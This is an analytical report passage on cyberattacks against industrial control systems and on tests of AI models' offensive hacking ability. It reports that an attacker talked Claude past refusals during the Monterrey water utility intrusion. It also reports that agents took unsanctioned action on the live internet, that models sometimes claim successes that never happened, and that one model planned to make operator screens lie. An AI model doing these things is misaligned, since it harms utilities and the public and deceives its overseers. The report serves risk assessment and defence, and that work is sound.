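In February 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had entered the control system of the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people, and raised the dose of a caustic chemical more than a hundredfold. An operator saw the cursor moving and immediately reversed the change. For two years people cited Oldsmar as a case in which a hacker had nearly poisoned a city.

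Then, in 2023, the former city manager called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion was the cause. Even by the sheriff's account, the water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone and would have passed sensors that could detect the change. Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence about attackers. It is slightly more useful as evidence about accidents, because someone with ordinary access may have entered a dangerous setting by mistake, and a person watching the screen corrected it.

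The British case may also look different in a few years. In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant for four days in July. The energy department confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator", according to The Irish Times (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran cyber attack targets small power generator*, the energy minister called the generator "tiny" and wrote that nobody had lost power, but did not comment on who was behind the incident or when it happened.

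SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* points out that almost everything else comes from that one newspaper story. Lee, who now runs Dragos, told SecurityWeek that the attacker was probably Iran but that "probably isn't enough in geopolitics", because another country could be trying to frame Iran. The four-day shutdown also doesn't prove that anything broke. TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown* suggests that the operators may have kept the plant closed while they checked that it was safe to restart.

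Phil Tonkin, also of Dragos, worries that attackers could repeat this kind of attack at many sites. Hundreds of small generators failing together might affect a national grid, even though a single failure would not. The Polish attackers apparently tried something like this with about 30 farms, but the grid kept running.

### The campaign against American controllers

Since at least March 2026, hackers affiliated with Iran have disrupted PLCs that American utilities and local governments had left reachable from the internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory it wrote with six other agencies, says a few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. The same group or its associates had compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign that began in November 2023. In the best-known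 case, they put anti-Israel messages on equipment at a Pennsylvania waterworks.

This group's attacks have since become more dangerous. At one American site, the attackers altered a controller's program to override the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that the attackers' changes had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to the operators. These functions were in controllers exposed to the internet, and the advisory doesn't report that anyone reached a separate safety instrumented system of the kind attacked in Triton. But the Triton attackers had spent years on one plant, while this group attacked whatever controllers it could find online.

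Removing a safeguard takes much less knowledge than creating a danger, because the attacker can wait for something to go wrong. As a rough illustration, the pressurised tank would have a disaster about once in 1,000 years if it lost its alarms and safety instrumented system and kept only the relief device. If the owner discovered the change after a week, the chance of a disaster during that week would be about 1 in 50,000. Someone who did the same to 1,000 such plants would have about a 2 percent chance of causing at least one disaster, without understanding any of the plants. Most waterworks hold nothing as dangerous as the tank's contents, so the real figure for this campaign is presumably far lower.

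The largest wave of attacks came in July. Minnesota's IT agency confirmed a "coordinated cyberattack" on more than 30 community water systems (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’ at more than 30 local water systems*). In one town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped. Workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). The worst case was in Georgia, where attackers locked operators out and shut down a pumping station. Water pressure fell, and about 300,000 customers, by Cyware's count, were advised to boil their water.

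The think tank CSIS graded the severity of the attacks it could find, 55 in nine states, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). CSIS rated the most damaging attack, the one in Georgia, "medium" and all the others "low" or "medium-low". The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) mentions flooding as well as lost pressure. It says the effect on each victim depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

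The known size of this wave of attacks has kept growing, so early counts are evidently a poor guide to how many attacks there were. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems in July, none of it causing significant disruption. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reports that by December Dragos had concluded that the attackers hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries, some of them in oil, gas and manufacturing. In some places the hackers had quietly altered machine settings.

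It is also uncertain who carried out the July attacks. US intelligence agencies blame Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), but the government had not officially attributed the attacks by mid-August. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* says that CyberAv3ngers, a group with ties to the Guards, claimed responsibility, but McLaughlin found that it had not.

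Some of this activity may have involved AI. Dragos thinks the malware that Iran-linked hackers used against a water utility was simple and probably written with AI's help, according to Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026). WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) relays a US warning from August about AI-generated attack scripts.

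### Does knowledge of the process explain the damage?

The Russian security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in its report on the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached any machinery. Its researchers call many modern attempts on industrial controls "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security interprets the report as showing that damage depends on whether the attackers understood the machinery, and gives two cases from Israel as examples.

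In the food plant, an intruder used the refrigeration controls to run the system in a way that destroyed its compressors. The intruder also changed the central controller's login details, which locked the operators out. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, and had to redesign it because the new compressors didn't match the old ones. This account comes from Profero, which handled the response and blames a group directed by the Iranian state.

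The other case is ZionSiphon, a program designed to raise chlorine levels and water pressure at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace found that the program deletes itself because of an error in its check for whether it has reached the right kind of target. The component that should change the chlorine level only adds text to a file. Only the component that copies the program to USB sticks works.

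These two cases don't clearly show that attackers succeed because they understand the industrial process. ZionSiphon deletes itself before any knowledge of water treatment could matter, so its makers needed a better programmer before they needed a chemist. The main evidence that the food plant's attacker understood refrigeration is that the compressors broke. But someone who tampered with enough refrigeration systems without understanding them might eventually destroy one by luck, and we would hear about that attempt and not the others.

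The older cases give the explanation mixed support. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 knew a lot about power grids but did little lasting damage, because crews could undo their work by hand. Coding errors were the immediate cause of failure in the Triton attack and the 2016 Kyiv attack. Attackers may have severely damaged the German steel mill without planning to. Process knowledge is therefore not enough to cause damage, and attackers may sometimes cause damage without it.

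Kaspersky's explanation works better for a narrower claim, that attackers need to understand a process to get a particular result from it. An attacker who would settle for any damage can rely on luck, but one who wants to release a large amount of toxic gas needs to know which failures would cause that and which would only trip a shutdown. Killing dozens of people is a very particular result, so the explanation is probably right for attacks meant to cause mass deaths.

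AI is much better at fixing code than at making up for a lack of engineering, so it matters a good deal which of the two causes attacks to fail. A current AI model would very likely have found the mistakes in ZionSiphon if its makers had asked. The error in Triton was harder to catch. It appeared on particular controllers in a running plant, and the attackers got it wrong again even after the first shutdown had given them a chance to learn.

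### Confirmed deaths

None of the cases described here, from Stuxnet to the attacks of 2026, caused any confirmed deaths. The same is true of the attacks on Ukraine's grid and on American water systems, some of which affected whole towns.

No deaths from these attacks have been confirmed, but some may have gone unrecorded. If two days without heating in a Ukrainian winter hastened the death of someone old and ill, the death certificate would probably not mention the cyberattack. The closest thing to a confirmed death from any cyberattack is a case reported by a London hospital trust. It said in 2025 that a patient's long wait for a blood test, during a ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier, had contributed to the patient's death. That attack hit office computers, and the attackers wanted money.

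Still, no known attack has killed dozens of people at once. How reassuring this is depends on why it hasn't happened.

### What the absence of deaths proves

One possibility is that hardly anyone has tried. If *n* independent attempts have all failed, the highest success rate that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 attempts, the formula gives about 3 percent. Most of the attackers who targeted American water systems in July were probably not trying to kill anyone, and many of the controllers they reached could not have been used to kill. Counting every targeted system as an attempt would therefore make killing people this way look harder than the evidence shows. Someone plausibly wanted the ability to kill in only three public cases: Triton, ZionSiphon and an April 2020 attempt to raise the chlorine in Israel's water supply, which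 CSIS attributes to Iran. For three attempts, the formula gives 63 percent, so the record is compatible with almost any success rate among people who seriously try.

The small number of serious attempts is some evidence that such attacks are difficult, since people tend not to attempt what they expect to fail at. It could equally be evidence of restraint. Alex Orleans of the email security company Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran seems to want psychological effects more than outright destruction. According to Small Wars Journal, the July attacks could have been a warning in which Iran held back its full strength, or they could have been about the best it could do. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either reading. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security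 company Palo Alto Networks, found that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months building its tools, a lot of effort for attacks that stopped only a few pumps. But if the April 2020 attack was Iran's, Iran has not always held back.

Some attacks could remain unknown to the public, though probably not many deadly ones. The public learned about Triton because the attackers' code failed. If it had worked, there might have been an explosion, and investigators might have blamed a mechanical fault, as they did after the first shutdown. Accidents that kill dozens are common enough that a single disguised attack wouldn't stand out. But a disaster of that size usually leads to a long investigation, and an attacker who wanted to frighten people or claim credit would have no reason to hide the attack.

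The war in Ukraine is the best test of whether restraint explains the record, because Russia has shown so little restraint there. Russia's hackers have more experience of attacking power grids than any others are known to have, and Russia has been trying to deprive Ukrainian cities of electricity and heat in winter. It has done this overwhelmingly with missiles and drones. ASIS International describes these strikes cutting off heat to Kyiv, whereas the blackouts caused by hackers lasted hours. Fear of retaliation can't explain Russia's reliance on bombing, so sabotage by computer must be less effective, less dependable or slower to prepare, even for a very capable state. A group without missiles faces a different choice, and the war is little evidence of what such a group would do if hacking became easier.

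## Tests of AI models on industrial systems

Researchers can measure how much easier AI makes hacking by putting a model on a cyber range, a simulated or laboratory network that exists for practising and measuring attacks. They give the model a goal, let it work as an agent and record how far it gets. Most ranges imitate office networks, but four of the five tests below included something industrial:

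| When | Test | Setting | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | US national laboratory, with Anthropic | Simulated water treatment plant | Recreated an attack in three hours instead of several weeks |
| 2025 | Dragos hacking contest | Puzzles about industrial security | 32 of 34 solved, sixth place |
| April and May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial network | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
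| Reported October 2026 | Booz Allen | Laboratory factory with real controllers and a robot arm | All 8 objectives |
| November 2026 | Zero Energy | Simulated office and research network | Solved in all 12 attempts |

The tests had different goals and different levels of difficulty, so the rows don't form a trend.

### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a range called Cooling Tower that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A model has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the controls. Another AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with no industrial systems. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

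In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, on both ranges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But it got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower and couldn't finish that range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also couldn't finish Cooling Tower.

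AISI rightly warned against concluding from this that the models were bad at industrial hacking, since a model that never reaches the controls provides no evidence of what it would do there. The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty, because the same model could finish 32 steps on one range and fail at seven on another.

AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version.

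Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The Cooling Tower result is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent, chance would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in four.

An attacker may care less about the model's exact success rate than about whether it can succeed at all. At 30 percent per attempt, five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. A failed attempt on a test range uses only computing time, while one at a plant might alert the operators. They might also not recognise it as an attack, as happened with the first shutdown at the Saudi petrochemical plant.

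### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress mainly with shorter hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of:

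$$\text{growth} = 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed considerably above both trends. AISI doesn't yet know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' ability to write software, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

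Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which would take almost two years at 4.7 months each, but Mythos Preview came out about six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison probably exaggerates the speed of progress, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model for hacking when it came out and six tasks are a small sample.

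AISI also had experts estimate the human times for more than half of the tasks instead of timing people, so those times could be too high or too low. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. This limit makes the figures understate what the models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

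These doubling times can't be assumed to hold for a whole attack on a plant. The tasks test skills such as taking programs apart and breaking into websites, where a model gets quick feedback on whether it has succeeded, but not whether it can work out what a chemical process will do when a valve closes. The closest evidence of an industrial trend is the change on Cooling Tower from no completions to three in ten, and that may only mean that the newer version was better at getting through the IT systems.

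### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026, AI models were also beating AISI's harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path deliberately included for the models to find.

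Zero Energy has no industrial part, despite its name. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for offices, network administrators and researchers. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section without any hints from AISI.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

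Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about the success rate. The lowest rate that would still produce 12 successes in a row 5 percent of the time is about 78 percent (0.05 to the power of 1/12). All twelve runs also used the same network, so they show that the model is reliable there but are much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could break into.

The models solved problems better than AISI had seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. These skills matter in industrial plants, where attackers often face equipment that no ready-made hacking tool covers. The evidence is still only indirect, because an experiment on a computer usually gives a clear result within seconds, while one on a running process may take hours or trigger a shutdown.

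AISI's report lists many ways the range was easier to attack than a real network. It had automatic security software but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. The computers lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one of the protections built into Windows because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the old equipment that companies accumulate. Some of these differences could have made the range harder to attack, since old equipment and careless users often make a real network easier to enter.

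AISI intended the models to break into the range's outer machines before reaching the protected internal ones, but the models exploited a mistake in the router that let them skip this step. This weakens the test as evidence about plants, which rely on a similar separation between the office and the controls. But plants make mistakes too, and staff at the Saudi plant had left the key switch on their safety controllers in the wrong position.

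The low cost matters much more for breaking into office networks than for sabotage. A thousand runs at the median price would cost $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford. But gathering intelligence was probably the largest expense of Stuxnet, according to Slayton, and a cheap intrusion reduces that expense only if the information is in files the intruder can steal.

Zero Energy also makes it likely that Cooling Tower's IT systems would no longer stop the best models. If so, a model's results on an industrial range would depend mostly on how well it handled the controls, which is what researchers most need to measure.

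### A water plant and a contest

The test with the most realistic industrial process is also one of the oldest. In summer 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, had Claude recreate cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, including its computers and physical process. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that the work took three hours instead of "multiple weeks".

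If multiple weeks means at least two working weeks of 40 hours, Claude was at least 27 times as fast. This is an estimate, not a measured comparison with human experts, and it seems to leave out the time PNNL spent preparing. The researchers had written tools that made it easier for Claude to act on the network, and Claude used them to turn plain-language instructions into a series of actions. When one of the tools failed, Claude switched to a different known method that the researchers hadn't supplied.

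PNNL's system, called ALOHA, was meant for defense. A plant's security staff can learn a lot by recreating an attack, fixing a weakness and running the same attack again, but they can seldom repeat weeks of expert work. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that PNNL hopes eventually to release ALOHA for anyone to use. Recreating an attack is easier than inventing one, because somebody has already worked out what to do. So although the PNNL result is good evidence that AI can speed up expert work on industrial systems, it is weak evidence that AI could replace the experts.

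The model in that test, Claude Sonnet 4, was already out of date when Anthropic published the result. A current model would presumably need less help, but it is hard to guess how much less from the office-network tests, where the main difficulty is different.

In 2025, Dragos ran a contest in which people and AI agents solved puzzles about industrial security. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's agent led between the seventh and eighth hours. The agent scored its first 10,000 points at a rate about 37 percent higher than the average for the top five human teams. The company paused it after 24 hours, and it finished sixth with 32 of the 34 puzzles solved. The top three human teams each solved 33, including the hardest one, which no other team solved.

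The contest is mostly evidence that AI agents were already fast at the routine parts of industrial security work in 2025, while the best people still had an advantage on the hardest problem. Its puzzles had known answers, and solving them did not involve moving any equipment.

### The Booz Allen factory

Booz Allen's laboratory test, in which AI models reached a control network in just over 16 minutes, was the most like a real industrial site. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a stand-in for a manufacturing plant with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm. The network had the layered zones of a working factory.

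The models achieved all eight objectives the consultancy set. For the last one, they found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it. The 16-minute time comes from a single run, so an attack can be that fast, but a typical one may well be slower.

The testers told the models which ranges of network addresses to look at but gave them no engineering documents or guidance about OT. The models still produced detailed plans. In one test, a model used network traffic to identify a safety-critical device, a protective relay, and worked out a way that might have let it take control of the relay. The attackers in Kyiv tried to disable the same kind of equipment in 2016. The model had only a plan, though, and because the relay protects electrical equipment, its failure wouldn't release a toxic chemical.

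This is some of the best evidence so far that AI can do part of the third stage of an industrial attack, understanding what the equipment does. But a robot arm is much easier to understand from the network than some other equipment, because its function is obvious and a model can see when it moves. Network traffic may show that a valve feeds a tank, but not how much poison is in the tank, whether the scrubber works or how close the nearest houses are.

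The models also recovered from mistakes. One of them edited the wrong version of an operator's screen and, when nothing changed, found the right one and took over the screen in the control room. The same model found a single point in the network that gave it access to fourteen devices, including every PLC it had identified. It wrote that it could send them commands and at the same time "make the operator screens lie". These are the direct and indirect manipulation that Cary and Cebul described in 2020.

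Security measures slowed the models down. Firewalls and monitoring tools obstructed them or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a motor setting prevented a remote start in one run. The models often found another way. Still, the delays and alerts could help a lot in a plant where operators are watching, because an operator needs some warning to respond to a 16-minute attack.

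The models mostly used simple methods that a skilled engineer could have used, relying on the devices' ordinary functions and default passwords. But they did in one run what used to take several specialists days of work. The result applies most clearly to plants that still have default passwords. Such plants do not seem to be rare, since hackers attacking American water systems found large numbers of controllers exposed to the internet. The test is a much less reliable guide to plants that have fixed these basic weaknesses.

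The models needed a person's approval before taking any physical action. This sensible precaution doesn't cast doubt on their ability to move the arm, but it means the test can't show how often an unsupervised model would break something by accident. That rate would matter more than the ability to move the arm for the scenario in which an AI agent damages a plant while pursuing another task.

### When someone is watching

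AISI's two older ranges had no one defending the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model could try one method after another without hiding its activity. Zero Energy was harder in this respect because it had automatic protection, but it also had no one to disconnect a computer or change a password when something looked wrong.

This could matter more at a plant than in an office. A thief who copies an office's files may be finished before anyone reads the alarm. An attacker trying to cause a dangerous chemical release may have to watch the process for days to learn how it behaves, then wait while a temperature or pressure slowly rises. During that time, an operator who notices the attack could switch to manual control or shut the process down.

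There is some evidence that AI models have improved less at evading detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model's average success rate was higher in finding and exploiting flaws (100 percent, up from 85) and in simulated network attacks (100 percent, up from 94), but almost unchanged in evading detection (52 percent, up from 51). The comparison covers only two models, and a success rate of about half in evasion is already considerable. Still, it suggests that tests on ranges where no one watches for intruders measure the skill that is improving fastest and omit evasion, which is improving more slowly.

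Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, because the same model solved Zero Energy every time and Zorz calls that network hardened too. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had good security by the standards of ordinary companies, with a few known gaps, and Irregular's hardest targets may have had fewer gaps.

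Small differences in scores may also matter more than they appear to. GPT-5.6 Sol was only 6 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's network tasks, but it never solved Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra always solved. One possible reason is that a small difference in the success rate at each step becomes a large one over a long attack. If an attack had 50 independent steps, a model that succeeded at each one 94 percent of the time would complete about 5 percent of its attacks, while one that succeeded 99 percent of the time would complete about 60 percent. A model that looks slightly too weak to attack an industrial network may therefore be closer to succeeding than its overall results suggest.

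Defenders can also design their networks to confuse AI attackers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that Booz Allen's "counter AI playbooks" cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 percent in testing. However, Booz Allen sells defences against AI attacks, and an attacker who knew about these methods could prepare for them. The result justifies testing such defences independently, but relying on them before then would be rash.

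### Between a moving arm and a disaster

Except for the PNNL simulation, these tests include little or none of the physics of an industrial process. The model succeeds when it obtains a password, reaches a controller or moves a device. At a chemical plant, an attacker who had done this would still have to know which combination of commands produces a dangerous state, and how the process will react as the controllers act to correct it.

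No model in these tests is reported to have defeated a working safety instrumented system. A cyber range also can't test a model against a relief valve unless the range includes one. In the pressurised tank example, an AI that defeated every digital layer would still face the relief device, which fails only 1 time in 100 however good the AI is at hacking.

The AI could avoid the relief device only by finding a danger that the device doesn't cover. That would take knowledge of the process, and the tests provide hardly any evidence about whether AI models have enough of it. Models may have a good deal, since they know a lot of textbook chemistry and engineering, and agents built on them kept the Korean air-drying plant within its target range in most runs. But Joo and Kim gave those agents a long description of the plant, and keeping a process stable takes different knowledge from finding a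 failure that the designers overlooked.

None of the tests measured deaths either. Researchers could get closer to doing so by connecting a cyber range to an accurate simulation of a dangerous process, with a safety instrumented system, relief devices and people at the controls. They could then record how often a model caused a release and estimate how many people it would reach. The results would show plant engineers which safeguards stop an AI, but they could also help attackers, so the researchers would have good reason to keep many of the details secret.

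### Autonomy, uplift and intent

Most of these tests measure what a model can do alone. Uplift, meaning how much a model could help a human attacker, is more relevant to the misuse scenario. Measuring it would require two groups of people with similar skills to attempt the same attack, one with access to the model and one without. AISI did not measure uplift for the models that solved Zero Energy.

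A model that can do most of an attack alone will probably help a novice a lot, because the novice has to supply little more than the goal. How much it would help an expert is harder to predict. An expert could steer the model away from dead ends, and Zorz reports AISI's view that human steering, better supporting software or a bigger budget could each improve on the Zero Energy results. On Cooling Tower, a person who could get past the IT systems might have given the April version of Mythos Preview direct access to the controls. Tests of models working alone may therefore underestimate what a skilled team could do with them.

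A model working alone is closer to the scenario of a misaligned AI, but the tests measure only its ability to attack. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the ranges and gave it access to them, so the results don't show whether a model would attack something without such instructions. In another test, however, AISI found agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

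AISI also switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so ordinary customers would find the models less helpful. But an attacker could avoid those safeguards by running a capable open-weight model, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* shows that such models can already complete at least one simulated attack.

### Who runs the tests

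Many of the organisations that publish these results have something to sell. Booz Allen announced a new security product, Vellox Labs Guile, along with its report on AI attackers. Alias Robotics published contest results for an agent it makes, and Dragos, which ran the contest, sells security for industrial plants. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, sells ranges and advertises them in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Anthropic sells Claude and benefits when people see it as a tool for defenders.

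This doesn't mean that the results are false. In a second set of tests, Booz Allen compared 18 American and Chinese models on an office network. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, it scored the models on their actions as recorded in network traffic and computer logs, not on what they claimed to have done. This is a good method because AI models sometimes report successes that never happened. Booz Allen concluded that a leading model could carry out an entire intrusion without human direction, which agrees with AISI's results on its own ranges.

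The larger problem is that a security company chooses how well to protect its testbed, which objectives to set and which results to publish. A result of eight out of eight attracts attention, so a company has more reason to publish it than to announce that its models got stuck at the first firewall. AISI has no product to sell, and it published failed attempts by models, including Mythos Preview's on Cooling Tower.

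This bias matters little for attacks on office networks, because AISI has found much the same thing as the companies. The evidence about industrial equipment is thinner, consisting mainly of three completed runs on Cooling Tower, PNNL's work with an old model and a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in its own laboratory. Booz Allen's test was the only one in which an AI moved real machinery, so it would be valuable for an independent laboratory to repeat it on equipment that Booz Allen didn't choose, with people defending the network.

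## Intrusions in which attackers used AI

Outside the laboratory, known attackers who used AI have mostly stolen data. In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it called the first cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by an AI. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), suspected Chinese state hackers had manipulated Claude into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world, and a few of the attempts succeeded. If "a few" means three or four, the success rate was 10 to 13 percent. Spies can accept a low success rate if each attempt takes little human labour. The same article reports that a small group used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries.

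These cases suggest that AI lets a few people attack many networks at once. They involve only the first stage of an industrial attack, which is reaching the office network. The best-documented attempt to get past that stage happened in Mexico.

### Monterrey

In late February 2026, Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was testing new ways to observe hackers online when it found a large, publicly accessible collection of one attacker's files. The files included long conversations with Claude about a campaign against Mexican government bodies that had begun in December. The attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records.

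Gambit asked Dragos to help with one of the victims, the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an analysis of more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts.

The attacker had told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. When instructed to delete logs, Claude objected that honest testers don't need to hide what they do. The attacker eventually got past these refusals, but Claude still turned down some later requests.

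Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and ran them. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish. OpenAI says its models refused the requests that broke its rules. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account that the attacker got advice from ChatGPT on moving through networks and on the risk of detection. Perhaps the models refused some requests and answered others that looked harmless.

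The main tool was a 17,000-line program, which Claude gave a name ending in "APEX PREDATOR". Dragos found that every technique in it was already public, but its analysts were impressed by how quickly Claude repaired and extended the program whenever something failed. Another program, for controlling the hacked computers, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to find out what was there, without mentioning industrial systems. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between a plant's controls and its office network. Staff could monitor and control equipment through the gateway's web page. Claude identified what the gateway was for, rated it a valuable target because it belonged to critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it.

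A single password protected the gateway. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guessing, both of which failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or learned anything about how the plant was running.

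The attack therefore completed the first stage but failed at the second, which was to cross into OT. The failure isn't very reassuring, because it depended on one password that happened not to be on the list. However, a correct guess would only have brought the attacker to the third stage, understanding the process, and the attacker had no apparent knowledge of waterworks and no known wish to damage one.

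### What AI added at Monterrey

Dragos thinks the most important thing Claude did was notice the gateway without being asked. This didn't take much expertise, since a hacker who looked up the product's name would probably have learned the same thing within minutes. But someone stealing personal records has little reason to look it up.

Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers break into office networks than go after OT, and that AI can steer those attackers towards OT. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 intruders a year get into utilities' office networks and only 20 of them are looking for OT. If AI points out the OT to the other 980 and one in ten of them tries to break into it, the number of attempts rises almost sixfold, from 20 to 118, even though none of the attackers has become better at industrial sabotage.

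Deaths would increase by much less than sixfold. Most of the additional intruders would want data or money, and wouldn't know how to cause a disaster even if they wanted to. They seem more likely to cause an accident by experimenting with equipment they don't understand, or to threaten a shutdown for ransom.

AI also made the attack faster. Dragos says Claude found the gateway within hours of getting into the office network, and did days or weeks of programming in hours. These are estimates by experienced analysts, who had no human team to compare it with. WaterISAC, the US water industry's security-sharing body, warns its members in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that they will have less time to notice a break-in before the intruder tries the controls.

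AI didn't give the attackers access to the process or any new industrial technique. It also wasn't responsible for the whole campaign, since Gambit found that the attackers broke into several of the other victims manually (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

The Monterrey attacker needed no specialised knowledge of industrial systems to find the gateway, but never got to the point where an attacker would need it. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, therefore went too far in telling Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need" such knowledge.

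In May 2026, Dragos said that current AI models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems and that it hadn't seen AI attack such systems autonomously. It based these claims on what real attackers had done. They are a poor guide to what the models could do, because models in the Booz Allen laboratory have since worked out what unfamiliar industrial equipment was for and moved some of it.

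### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

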